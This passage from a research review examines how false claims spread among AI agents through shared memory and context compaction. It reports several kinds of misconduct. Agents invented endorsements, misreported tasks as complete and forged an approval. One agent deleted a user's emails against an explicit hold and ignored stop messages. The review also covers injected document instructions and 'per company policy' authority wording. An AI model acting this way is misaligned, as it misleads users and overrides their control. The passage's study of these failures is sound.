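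Kozobarich reports that the supposed validation was then saved to memory as something to include in all future outreach. Other agents repeated the claim and exaggerated it. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and Sonnet 3.7 wrote that Heifer had praised its potential for addiction recovery programmes. Sonnet 4.5 told another charity that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, but o3 had run that test. Most of the agents' emails went to addresses they had invented, which limited the damage. Nobody reports correcting the claim in the agents' memories.

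The shared claim is at most part of the explanation. The same Claude models later promoted a puzzle game without a false endorsement from another agent, and most of them began inventing users and testimonials after five to ten emails. So these models exaggerate in promotional emails even without a shared false claim, and Sonnet 4.5's mistake probably gave them a common story to exaggerate. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent only seven outreach emails, and Tekofsky found them truthful.

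### The suspected impersonation

A more recent chain, from August 2026, began with a missing message. The account is an unconfirmed reconstruction by one commentator, floomf2653, in *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, who links to the Village's recordings and warns that the times are approximate. It disputes a draft post in which three of the agents describe the incident as a real impersonation. It has at least one error, dating some of the events to August 5 while linking to a recording from August 6.

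Claude Opus 4.6 had an unpaid loan on Manifold Markets, a prediction market that uses play money. On August 6, someone broke into its account and transferred out most of its balance. Claude Opus 4.5 was passing messages between Opus 4.6 and the site's users, and one user asked Opus 4.5 to tell Opus 4.6 to send its remaining balance to the lender. Opus 4.5 posted the request in the agents' chat and forwarded it to a second user. Opus 4.6 refused. Opus 4.5 told two people about the refusal, but not the second user, so its conversation with that user ended with Opus 4.5 apparently urging Opus 4.6 to pay everything.

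Meanwhile GLM-5.2, which was responsible for the agents' well-being, was monitoring messages to Opus 4.6. It warned the group of a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign" and numbered the suspicious messages as instances of what it called Pattern 14. About half an hour later, Opus 4.6 edited its own memory, replacing an instruction to ignore spam with one to ignore any pressure connected with the loan.

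The next morning, Opus 4.5 reread the unfinished conversation. It didn't remember sending the messages, which contradicted the group's agreed story, and it suspected that someone had hacked it. GLM-5.2 accepted this without considering that Opus 4.5 might be mistaken, and the draft post listed it as instance 66 of Pattern 14. Only the commentator corrected the error, in a reply to the draft.

GLM-5.2 could have looked for the messages in the previous day's record. Instead it apparently compared the report with its list of earlier cases, and the report matched them. The suspicion wasn't absurd, because the real break-in had made another attack more plausible. The commentator also argues that GLM-5.2's warnings led Opus 4.6 to decide not to repay the loan. The timing is consistent with this, but the break-in alone could have made Opus 4.6 more cautious.

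### Files and messages in Agents of Chaos

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own machines, email accounts and access to a chat server, and had twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. The agents ran on an open-source system called OpenClaw, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 as the model. OpenClaw inserts several files into the model's input at every turn, including the agent's operating instructions. The agent can edit all of these files, so a mistake it writes down can become an instruction as well as a memory.

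Much of the study concerns deliberate manipulation, but some cases involve false records. One researcher asked an agent called Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it eventually reset its email program and announced, "Email account RESET completed." It had lost its access to the mail without making sure that the secret was gone. Another agent or person who relied on that message would have believed that the email no longer existed. Shapira and colleagues found several such cases, in which an agent reported a task as complete but the state of the system contradicted the report.

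Bau Lab (2026) reports that one agent taught another a skill it had learned, so messages between agents carry useful knowledge as well as errors. In another case, a user added harmful instructions to an online document that an agent had helped to write, and the agent tried to follow them and shared the document. This was an attack, but an honest mistake could spread in the same way. An agent that remembers writing a document can't assume the text hasn't changed.

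Two agents correctly rejected a suspicious request, but Kozobarich points out that both relied on the same sign of identity, which an attacker might have compromised, and that they treated their agreement as a second confirmation. The study can't show how common such problems are, because Shapira and colleagues set out to find vulnerabilities, not to estimate rates, and they used OpenClaw in a multi-user setting that its developers advise against.

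### Copies that look like confirmation

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how copies affect a shared store. Teams of six agents worked for six rounds on invented facts, which the models couldn't have known from training. A separate agent then answered questions using only the store. The researchers repeated this with Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5.

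When the store held one false statement and no competing true one, the answering agent, which had no other source, repeated the false statement in 97 to 99 percent of tests, depending on the model. When a true statement stood beside the false one, only 15 percent of answers gave the false version alone, though many gave both. With three or more false statements against one true one, the share giving only the false version rose to 42 percent. All the results with a competing true statement come from one type of scenario, in which an authoritative confirmation arrived two rounds later.

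One defence is to admit a statement only if two independent sources support it. Li and colleagues tried this with software that counted near-identical texts as one source. It blocked every word-for-word copy of a false statement. But when a copy was reworded, the software counted it as a second source, and the answering agent adopted the falsehood in 68 percent of tests. Agents often reword what they read when they take notes, so this weakness matters in practice. The rule also admitted only 5 to 13 percent of true statements, compared with 12 to 31 percent of false ones.

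The researchers then gave the software perfect information about which source had copied which, and it blocked reworded copies too. But when two sources had independently made the same false statement, the software accepted it in 95 percent of cases, about as often as it accepted true statements. Knowing that three notes come from one guess doesn't show whether the guess was right.

In a further test, the agents could write to the store but not read it. Claude Opus 5 agents proposed 2.2 statements per run instead of 8.3, so about three quarters of their earlier statements had depended on reading the store. The number of false entries across 60 runs hardly changed, at 27 instead of 28. Reading one another's notes had produced more agreement but almost no new falsehoods. The Village's agents, by contrast, exaggerated the false claim about Heifer as they repeated it. Six rounds may be too few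 for such exaggeration to develop.

### An outdated notice in six agent systems

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put an outdated but plausible notice about moving to a new data source into the standing instructions of the agent that began a group's work. They then counted how many agents went on to rely on it. They tested six popular software frameworks for organising agents into groups. In five, every agent ended up relying on the notice, including in groups with an agent assigned to review the work or test its quality.

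How far the notice spread depended on where it started. In two of the frameworks, a supervisor hands out tasks to workers and collects the results. A notice planted with the supervisor reached every agent. One planted with a worker reached only 9.7 percent of agents in LangGraph and 15.9 percent in CrewAI, because it could spread only if the supervisor adopted it. Like a notice planted with the supervisor, an error in a shared document that every agent reads can reach all of them.

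The researchers also built a mathematical model of the spread. In its simplest case, $k$ of the agents that send messages to a given agent have adopted the false statement, and each has a chance $\beta$ per round of passing it on. The chance that the agent adopts it in that round is

$1-(1-\beta)^k$

In groups where all the agents talk to one another, the best fit was a $\beta$ of 0.37, which gives one such sender a 37 percent chance of persuading an agent and three a 75 percent chance between them. The formula counts each repetition as a separate attempt to persuade, even if every sender got the statement from the same place. It matched the observed spread closely. In the same fit, agents had only a 2.5 percent chance per round of dropping the statement.

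Xie and colleagues also argue that late corrections take more work. In a group building software, the error had affected an average of 1.0 rounds of work before a correction at step 2, and 3.9 rounds before one at step 6. These figures show that the error had more time to spread, but they don't measure how much harder it was to remove.

Putting the notice in an agent's standing instructions probably made it more persuasive, since models are trained to follow such instructions. The paper's separate tests of deliberate attacks suggest that apparent authority matters a lot. When the researchers inserted a bare false claim through an ordinary input in the LangChain framework, it reached the final product in at most 3.3 percent of runs. Adding official-sounding wording, such as "per company policy", raised the rate to between 85 and 97 percent. An agent that writes "confirmed" next to its own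 guess may accidentally have a similar effect.

### Groups that give the same false answer

A group can also persuade an agent to abandon a correct answer. In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) compare this to the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory. They used 4,838 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as history, common misconceptions and specialist knowledge. A model first answered each question alone, then answered again after reading a discussion in which other agents argued for a plausible wrong answer.

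In one version, the other agents had no roles and simply agreed with one another. In another, each had a role: one proposed the wrong answer, one invented supporting details, one stressed that everybody agreed, one posed as an expert, and one expressed doubts before giving in. To test a form of consolidation, the researchers also condensed the discussion into a short summary of beliefs and gave the model only this summary when they asked again.

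All 13 models made more errors immediately after the discussion. With the role-playing group, GPT-5's error rate rose from 17.6 to 41.6 percent and Qwen3-235B's from 25.5 to 74.8 percent. The table shows how often five of the models abandoned an initially correct answer after a discussion without roles.

| Model | Correct answers lost right after the discussion | Correct answers lost when working from the summary |
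|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.42% | 2.96% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.45% | 11.34% |
| GPT-4o | 46.04% | 36.53% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53.26% | 49.40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.69% | 85.13% |

For most models, the summary did less damage than the full discussion, but Llama 3.1 8B did much worse with the summary. Xu and colleagues attribute GPT-5's recovery to self-correction, but the wrong answer may also have been worded less firmly in its summaries.

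The published figures for summaries of the role-playing discussions are less reliable. According to the paper, GPT-5 lost 1.67 percent of its correct answers in this condition but had an error rate of 39.33 percent. If both figures referred to the same questions, the error rate could be no higher than about 19 percent. Most of the other models' figures for this condition conflict in the same way.

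Two defences changed the model's instructions. One instructed it to settle on its own answer first and justify any change, and the other to examine how the speakers were trying to persuade it. After the discussion without roles, GPT-4o gave up 46.0 percent of its correct answers with no defence, 17.8 percent with the first defence and 26.5 percent with the second. A third defence trained the model to resist false arguments, which cut Llama 3.1 8B's losses with the role-playing group from 99.5 to 18.2 percent. However, the trained model also gave up 38.5 percent of its correct answers when all the other agents supported them. Adding examples of helpful advice to the training reduced this to 1.1 percent, with losses to false arguments at 21.5 percent. Xu and colleagues report an average reduction of 74.4 percent from their defences.

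These were scripted discussions in which everyone else was wrong, so they can't show how often a real group would correct itself. Without roles, the effect increased with group size up to seven agents, then levelled off. With roles, it peaked at six, and with nine or more agents the model made fewer errors than it did alone. The researchers suspect that such a large, well-coordinated group made the model suspicious.

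### When other agents catch an error

Developers often expect agents in a group to check one another. When this worked, the agent that caught the error usually could check the evidence itself and did. Sonnet 3.7 exposed o3's invented election result by counting the votes. During the loan dispute, Opus 4.6 refused to act on a request relayed by Opus 4.5 and asked the user to write to it directly. The agents looking for the contact list had no such evidence, only o3's claim, an empty file and one another's notes. Li and colleagues cite research by Becker and colleagues, also from 2026, in which majorities could correct misinformed agents. A majority can presumably help when most of its members start with the right information.

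Having one model check statements before they entered the store didn't solve the problem in Li and colleagues' experiment. The model judged each statement along with the evidence cited for it. The Qwen judge admitted every false statement. Claude Opus 5 was stricter but no better at telling true statements from false ones, admitting 47 percent of the false statements and 44 percent of the true ones.

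A raw log doesn't always settle a dispute either. In a Village game with secret saboteurs, Sonnet 4.5 revealed in the group chat that it was one of them, then denied having done so. Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped messages, but Sonnet 4.5 insisted the others were confusing its private memory with the chat, and some of the other agents began to doubt the evidence. Kozobarich reports that the agent that first noticed the admission apologised for spreading unverified information.

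Checking can even create an error. Davis (2025), in *The Best Lack All Conviction*, describes a day in November 2025 when Opus 4.5 replied to his comment on its blog and told the other agents. Sonnet 4.5 mistakenly thought that the comment was on its own blog, searched its posts, found nothing and announced that the comment didn't seem to exist. Opus 4.5 realised that Sonnet had looked in the wrong place, but when it checked its own page, it misread the layout and concluded that it had never replied. It replied again and then saw both replies, but still published a post saying that it had hallucinated the first one. A reader who had seen both replies pointed out the mistake, and Opus 4.5 passed the correction on to the other agents about an hour after Sonnet's announcement.

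## Failures traced back to a statement in a summary

In most of the incidents described so far, people noticed an agent behaving strangely and then looked for an explanation in its notes. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, were more systematic. They identified the action that caused the failure in every failed run from one set of tasks, and found that the agent was usually acting on a statement in one of its summaries. In July 2026, a Claude Code user published a similar account of two false results.

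### What the summaries contained

An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna attempted 90 tasks three times each. The tasks came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated apps for things like texting and payments. Min and Chen limited the context window to 4,096 tokens, far less than the model can handle, so that compaction would happen mid-task. The same model wrote the summaries, following the compaction prompt of OpenClaw, the open-source system used in *Agents of Chaos*. The runs produced 667 summaries with 26,881 entries in total.

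Min and Chen checked how many of these were unsupported entries, meaning entries with no source in the apps' outputs or the previous summary. They used Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text, and counted an entry as unsupported if Jev's probability that it had a source was below 50 percent.

| Section of the summary | Entries | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
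| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All sections | 26,881 | 17.9% |

These shares are upper bounds, because Jev often misses real sources. When other models labelled a sample of 300 decisions and to-dos, Jev recognised only 64.2 percent of the entries they considered supported. Based on the published percentages, these models found no source for about 18 percent of the sample, while Jev would have marked about 45 percent as unsupported. The true shares for decisions and to-dos are therefore probably well below those in the table.

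The 86.1 percent for pending requests is also inflated because some of the "unsupported" entries are the user's own instruction. OpenClaw automatically copies that instruction to the top of the pending requests, but Min and Chen don't count it as a source because it stays in the model's input after compaction. OpenClaw's software also partly accounts for the low figure for identifiers, because it adds recent ones that the model left out.

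The definition can also hide errors because it treats the previous summary as a source. A claim invented at the first compaction counts as supported if the second summary repeats it. The unsupported share fell from 29.2 percent in first summaries to 12.6 percent in third and later ones, but some of that drop may be due to repetition rather than better evidence.

In the labelled sample, unsupported entries were correct almost as often as supported ones (90.6 percent compared with 92.2 percent). For example, a plan to send a message next has no source in any app, but it may be the right plan.

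### Why compaction prompts produce such entries

Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems, and 21 of them include a request for decisions or next steps. Codex's prompt, for example, includes "What remains to be done (clear next steps)". The model has to work out next steps itself as it writes the summary, because an app's output can show that a payment went through but not what the agent should do next. Claude Code isn't in the survey because Anthropic doesn't publish its prompt.

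OpenClaw's software checks that each summary contains all five headings, the identifiers and the user's request, and prompts the model to try again if something is missing. These checks don't test whether the summary's statements are true.

Unlike the bakery's delivery date, most unsupported decisions and to-dos did not pass from summary to summary. Only 20.5 percent appeared again in the next summary, and 5.3 percent were still there three summaries later. Yet by Jev's count, each summary had about four of them, from the first onward. The model was writing new ones at each compaction, so deleting them once would not have kept them out.

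However, Min and Chen counted an entry as carried over only if its wording stayed nearly identical, so a mistaken idea that the model rephrased would have counted as new. Their figures show that the sentences rarely lasted, but the mistaken ideas behind them could have lasted longer.

### From the failed check back to the entry

Of the 270 runs, 44 failed. Min and Chen excluded nine because the benchmark's solution compared song lengths in seconds with workout lengths in minutes, and no method solved those tasks. For each of the remaining 35, model annotators started from the check the run had failed, identified the action responsible, and looked for a summary entry that the action carried out. A script confirmed that the entries and actions they quoted were in the logs.

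In 29 of the 35 runs, the failing action followed a specific entry. The apps' earlier outputs supported 4 of these entries, contradicted 3 and gave no support for the other 22. A second round of annotation agreed with the first in every run on whether the action had followed an entry. However, models did the annotation in both rounds, and different models can make the same mistakes.

| What was wrong with the entry | Failed runs | Example |
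|---|---|---|
| It restated the task with a different meaning | 15 | Sending a friend the whole movie list |
| It added a result for the agent to report | 5 | "Verify and report the resulting transaction" after a refund |
| It contradicted an app's output | 3 | A wrong total for one roommate's payments |
| It repeated an earlier choice by the agent or presented a partial result as complete | 6 | |
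| The failing action did not follow an entry | 6 | |

In the movie-list task, the user asks the agent to reply to a friend, Leslie, with movie titles "as per their request". The user has a note that lists movies, but Leslie wants only some of them. During compaction, the model wrote this to-do: "Send Leslie the comma-separated movie list by text message." The to-do has the right person and app but leaves out the limit to the titles Leslie asked for. The agent sent every title in the note and failed the task.

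The software never compacts the user's instruction, so the words "as per their request" were still in the model's input when the agent sent the message. That phrase should have sent the agent back to Leslie's message, though the message itself may have dropped out of the input. The agent instead followed the to-do, which was more specific and looked like the result of work already done. The to-do was wrong because of an omission, as with the bakery's note.

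The other examples differ in how much harm they would do. In the refund task, the user wanted only a refund, but the agent also submitted the number 8217 as an answer. The benchmark counts this as a failure because the agent should not have submitted an answer, though a real user might not have minded. In the roommate task, the user asked for the total sent to all roommates. The summary listed "Jennifer Powell: $531.00", which did not match the transactions in the payment app, and the agent used the wrong figure in its total.

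The app had already supplied the correct transactions in that case. Having such evidence available seems to be common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 72 percent of failed runs, the agents' history contained evidence against the error before the failure, and that in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on it.

The 35 failures are not independent evidence, because they came from only 10 task templates. AppWorld generates several variants of a task from each template, which Min and Chen call a scenario. One scenario produced nine failures, all of them among the 15 with a restated task. When Min and Chen counted each combination of scenario and failure pattern once, the action followed a summary entry in 15 of 19 cases, which is close to the original proportion.

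### Whether the entries caused the failures

A run that failed after the agent followed an entry might have failed without it, since the model could have misread the user's request in the same way with the full history. Agents are supposed to act on their to-do lists, so many actions in successful runs presumably followed entries too. Min and Chen don't give a matching count for those runs, so it's hard to say how unusual 29 out of 35 is.

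In another of their examples, a summary entry made failure possible but not certain. A user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The log recorded each habit as yes or no, so the agent should have changed the answer for meditation to no. The summary instead recorded a decision to leave meditation out, and in two of three runs the agent deleted the line and failed. In the third run, the agent succeeded despite the same entry in the summary.

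Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished transcript can never distinguish a cause from something that merely occurred alongside the failure. They propose restoring the agent and its environment to the moment before the failure, changing only the suspected part of the history, and letting the agent continue. The restoration also needs testing. In one experiment with random tool failures, snapshots that looked identical led to different results from the original run in 20 of 24 cases. The snapshots did not include the random-number generator's state, and the differences disappeared once it was added.

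*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) reports a test of this kind on AppWorld. At each of 197 compactions, Min, Wu and colleagues restored the apps and let the agent finish the task nine times with the summary and nine times with the text it had replaced. In the 15 failed runs they examined, 43 of the 67 compactions made no difference to the success rate, 20 lowered it and 4 raised it. Twelve of the 15 runs had at least one compaction that lowered it, usually just one or two.

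That result makes it more plausible that summaries contributed to most of the failures Min and Chen traced. But 27 compactions in 22 successful runs also lowered the success rate. Many of the effects were small. With nine attempts on each side, one extra failure counts as a reduction, and only 11 of the 197 compactions cut the success rate by more than 50 percentage points. The test also replaced whole summaries, so it can't show whether the damage came from a particular sentence or from something missing. A more precise test would delete one entry and leave the rest, which is roughly what Min and Chen's filter for unsupported entries does.

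Even a summary that doesn't cause a failure can slow the agent down. An earlier study, *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026), compared the agent's next few actions with and without the new summary at 590 compactions. With the summary, the agent's first action was about 11 percentage points more likely to produce an error, and the agent repeated more of its earlier tool calls.

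Min and Chen's method probably undercounts omissions. It relies on finding the entry behind an action, which tends to turn up statements because a missing fact leaves no entry to find. In one trace from Chen and colleagues, for example, the summary dropped the right answer, and the agent investigated one of the remaining candidates. Annotators could have counted a failure caused by a missing fact among the six that followed no entry, or blamed it on the to-do the agent acted on instead.

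The choice of tasks may have a similar effect. An AppWorld agent that has lost a phone number can look it up again, and Min and colleagues found that 151 of the 197 compactions led to extra steps. A missing fact in AppWorld may therefore only slow the agent down, while an agent with a wrong to-do has no reason to look anything up. An agent can't always look up an instruction that the user gave only once, early in a conversation. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) examines what happens when compaction drops such an instruction.

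### A killed process and two results that nobody had saved

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) is a Claude Code user's account of what happened after they ran a script on July 11, 2026. The script was meant to send a series of queries to an outside service and save the answers in a file. Answers to the first two queries, labelled A1 and A2, appeared in the terminal, but the script ran past a time limit and the system killed it before it could save them.

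When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit code, which is normally zero if the program succeeded. Here the code was 143, which means the program had received a signal to terminate. Claude Code then compacted the session, and the summary listed A1 and A2 as completed, with values from their answers. It didn't mention that the process had ended abnormally.

The first session had run on Claude Opus 4.7. A new session, on Claude Opus 4.6, started from the summary and treated both results as confirmed. So did the user, and so did Claude in a separate chat where the user mentioned them. The output file later revealed the mistake, because it contained only 11 failed query attempts.

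The summary treated output that had appeared in the terminal as if it had been saved. Terminal text shows that a program produced a result, but not that the result still exists. A database change likewise counts as complete only once the database has written a record of it to permanent storage, regardless of what appeared on screen earlier. An accurate entry would have been "A1 and A2 returned answers, but the script was killed before saving them." The summary left out the second half.

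Comparing the summary with the raw log might not have caught this, because the answers were in the terminal output. By Min and Chen's definition, the values for A1 and A2 would probably count as supported. To catch the problem, someone had to look at the exit code or open the file.

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* is one user's account of one incident, and parts of it are unclear. If the system killed the script before it saved anything, the 11 failed attempts in the file must have come from somewhere else, perhaps another run, but the account doesn't explain this. The author blames the way Claude Code compacts sessions, but concedes that Anthropic hasn't documented the process in enough detail to be sure. The author also calls the failure reproducible and lists steps to reproduce it, but reports no repeat trials. The account appeared the same day as the session it describes, which left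 little time to check.

The author says three more errors from the same two days had the same structure. In one, a database had failed to synchronise for 20 days while the model reported that it was working. In these cases the model asserted something it hadn't checked, but the account doesn't link any of them to a false line in a summary.

How often this could happen depends partly on how often sessions compact. In coding sessions collected by SyFI TraceLab at the University of Washington, 4.4 percent of Claude sessions and 17.4 percent of Codex sessions had at least one compaction. Most short sessions are therefore safe from this error. Among sessions that compacted, Claude sessions averaged 2.3 compactions and Codex sessions averaged 4.2.

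### An old line in a session file

A memory file can mislead later sessions even without compaction. *The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026) comes from a two-person Japanese calligraphy business that uses about a dozen agents, each with its own memory file. Nine of these files had grown to between 9 and 122 kilobytes. One agent gave three confident wrong answers based on an old status line in its file, and only checking the original source corrected each one.

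The business then emptied some of the files and told the agents to look up current information when they needed it, but this did not stop notes from accumulating. One agent's session file shrank to 2 kilobytes, while a second file that it also read at startup had grown to 66 kilobytes and referred to 144 past sessions.

The file sizes are direct measurements, but as the report acknowledges, they show only how much old text the agents read, not how much harm it did. The evidence for the three wrong answers is even weaker, because it comes from a note in the agent's own file.

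## Experiments on what compaction leaves out

Two studies from 2026 looked for omissions more directly than Min and Chen did, by compacting a history that contained a chosen user instruction and checking whether the instruction was in the summary.

### The email deletion and its reconstruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She also told it, "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent started deleting emails anyway. Her screenshot shows commands to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on a list of emails to keep. Yue sent four messages in three minutes, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer.

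Yue said that the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. She is the only source for this explanation, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes it to her. The extent of the damage is also unclear, because Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the database entry records only an attempt to delete emails. A lost instruction would explain why the agent started, but not why it continued after Yue told it to stop.

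*Lost in Context Compaction* describes an experiment based on this case. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and had an inbox of 460 emails and a tool that could delete them. The user asked for suggestions and wrote, "don't act until I tell you to". When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it with a prompt called Pi, which OpenClaw uses. A scripted user then sent only messages such as "Continue." The researchers produced 20 summaries this way and resumed from each one five times.

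The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary left out the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those, compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept it. The size of this difference is uncertain because the 25 sessions came from only five summaries. The researchers also did not test an agent that continued with the full history, so some deletions might have happened even without compaction.

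At least one summary also misstated the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had asked only for suggestions. The agent then deleted ten emails. The omission and the misstatement reinforced each other, because an agent whose task is to delete emails has no reason to wait for permission.

The researchers then repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, and the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote a statement resembling the user's approval and acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and deleted emails at the same time. The summaries were unchanged, so any misstatement of the task remained, which may partly explain why repeating the instruction did not prevent all the deletions.

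### How often an instruction survives

The same researchers built a larger test, CONPACT, to measure how often compaction preserves side constraints, which tell an agent how to do its work and continue to apply in later steps. They wrote 15 constraints on what an agent may do, what information it may reveal, how it should work, which of several valid options it should choose and how it should format its answers. One requires the agent to draft emails but never send them.

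They added each instruction to the first user message in 50 long histories, which made 750 test instances each for chat, tool use and web research. Most histories were about 100,000 tokens long. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each compacted version still contained the instruction, and its judgments matched a human's on all 50 cases checked.

| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
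| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes words without rewriting | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
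| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

These figures average about 17 percent, but that average isn't representative of any of the methods. GPT-5.4-mini kept about half of the instructions on average, even though its histories were 220,000 tokens long. The Pi prompt includes a heading for the user's constraints and preferences, which Anthropic's default prompt lacks. The heading seems to have helped in tool use and research, but not in chat.

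The chat scenario is also the least realistic. The researchers assembled each history from about 128 separate conversations, so the summary had to retain an instruction from the first conversation, which was followed by more than 250 user messages, many on other subjects. A person summarising such a history might also assume the instruction no longer applied.

To test real instructions written by people, the researchers collected 126 constraints from GitHub issues, where developers report bugs and request changes, and the histories of the coding agents that worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6 percent of the constraints. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5 percent, far more than in the main test, because the agents had sometimes repeated the constraint while working.

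### From a missing instruction to a broken one

An agent can comply with an instruction by chance, or ignore one that is still in its input. The researchers therefore also gave gpt-oss-120b a question with two possible answers, only one of which obeyed the instruction. They calculated how much of the instruction's effect remained after compaction:

$ER = \dfrac{c_{comp} - c_{none}}{c_{top} - c_{none}}$

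Here $c_{comp}$ is the share of answers that obey the instruction when the model works from the compacted history, $c_{none}$ is the share with a full history that never contained it, and $c_{top}$ is the share when it appears right before the question. For tool use with gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, these were 60.7, 46.1 and 98.4 percent, so about 28 percent of the instruction's effect remained after compaction.

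However, with the full history and the instruction at its start, the model gave the obedient answer only 65.1 percent of the time, which is about 36 percent of the possible effect by the same formula. Most of the loss therefore occurred even without compaction, because the instruction was about 100,000 tokens earlier in the context.

In a further test on six of the instructions, the model could call tools and write freely instead of choosing an answer. Among the cases that could be judged, it complied in 31.8 percent when it had only a summary, 73.4 percent when it had the full history, and 99.7 percent when the instruction was repeated after the summary. Compaction reduced compliance much more than the length of the history did.

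The GitHub constraints show that a missing instruction doesn't always matter. LLMLingua-2 kept only 0.8 percent of them, but the model still chose the obedient answer 80.2 percent of the time. Repeating the constraint before the question raised compliance by 8 to 17 percentage points, depending on the method. Many of these constraints may describe what a competent programmer would do anyway, or the model may have inferred them from the work in the history.

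### Why long histories lose more

Summaries grow much less than the text they replace. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), Cim, Topcu and colleagues had four models summarise histories of different lengths. When the input grew 48-fold, from about 2,000 to 98,000 tokens, the average summary grew only about threefold, from 981 to 3,015 tokens. Asking for a "very detailed" summary instead of a "concise" one made little difference. Cim and colleagues suspect that the models learned a typical summary length from their training examples.

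The same history can also produce different summaries. Cim and colleagues had models summarise each input ten times. For inputs of 4,000 tokens, the standard deviation of summary length was 20 to 34 percent of the average, depending on the model. For inputs of 96,000 tokens, it was 43 to 172 percent. The content also varied more for long inputs. An instruction that survived one compaction might therefore be lost if the software compacted the same history again.

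CONPACT measures how many instructions survive compaction. In tool-use histories of only 10,000 tokens, the best methods kept about 90 percent of them. Retention also depended on where the instruction appeared. With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, retention at 100,000 tokens was 36 percent for instructions at the start, 57 percent in the middle and 80 percent at the end. Yue gave her instruction before the agent read a large inbox, so it was probably far from the end when compaction began.

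Users can make an instruction slightly more likely to be retained by changing its wording. In tool use, adding "This is an important constraint" raised retention for gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's prompt from 9.1 to 22.0 percent. Also specifying that the instruction applied for the rest of the session raised it only to 24.1 percent. Repeating an instruction at different points also helped, mostly over the first ten repetitions, and the benefit levelled off at about 30.

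### A separate list of instructions

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that writes the summary to keep every lasting instruction. In the chat scenario, this raised the share of instructions kept from 1.3 to 24.8 percent for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3 to 37.6 percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B, so most were still lost.

The researchers got much better results by keeping instructions out of the summarising process. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks each user message as it arrives for any instruction that would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. The software adds each such instruction to a list as one sentence, with a short quotation as evidence. After each compaction, it appends the list to the summary.

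This list contained between 90.3 and 95.1 percent of the instructions, depending on the scenario. Average compliance rose from about 54 percent to between 93.4 and 96.3 percent, close to the result when the correct instruction was placed directly before the question. The extra reading took at most about 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history. Part of the gain in compliance probably comes from the list's position, since instructions near the end of the input are easier for the model to follow.

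The test doesn't show how often the small model adds things that aren't lasting instructions. The researchers describe no step for removing an instruction that the user later withdraws, so outdated instructions could build up in the list. They tested the extractor only on the 15 instructions they had written themselves, not on the GitHub constraints or in the inbox experiment. The extractor's prompt excludes instructions that apply only to the current task, which might include "don't act until I tell you to."

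### Three long benchmarks

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested whether losing so much information in compaction lowers scores on long tasks. They ran OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, on three benchmarks. In PaperBench, the agent writes code to reproduce a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program from documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. In PostTrainBench, it improves a small language model through further training.

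The researchers varied the point at which compaction began from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Starting at 160,000 tokens led to an average of about 15 compactions per run for GPT-5.4 and 28 for GPT-5.3-Codex, compared with two or fewer when starting at 380,000. The scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which both have context windows of about a million tokens, hardly changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench when compaction began at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it began at 260,000 or later. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview compacted too rarely for its runs to reveal much about the effect.

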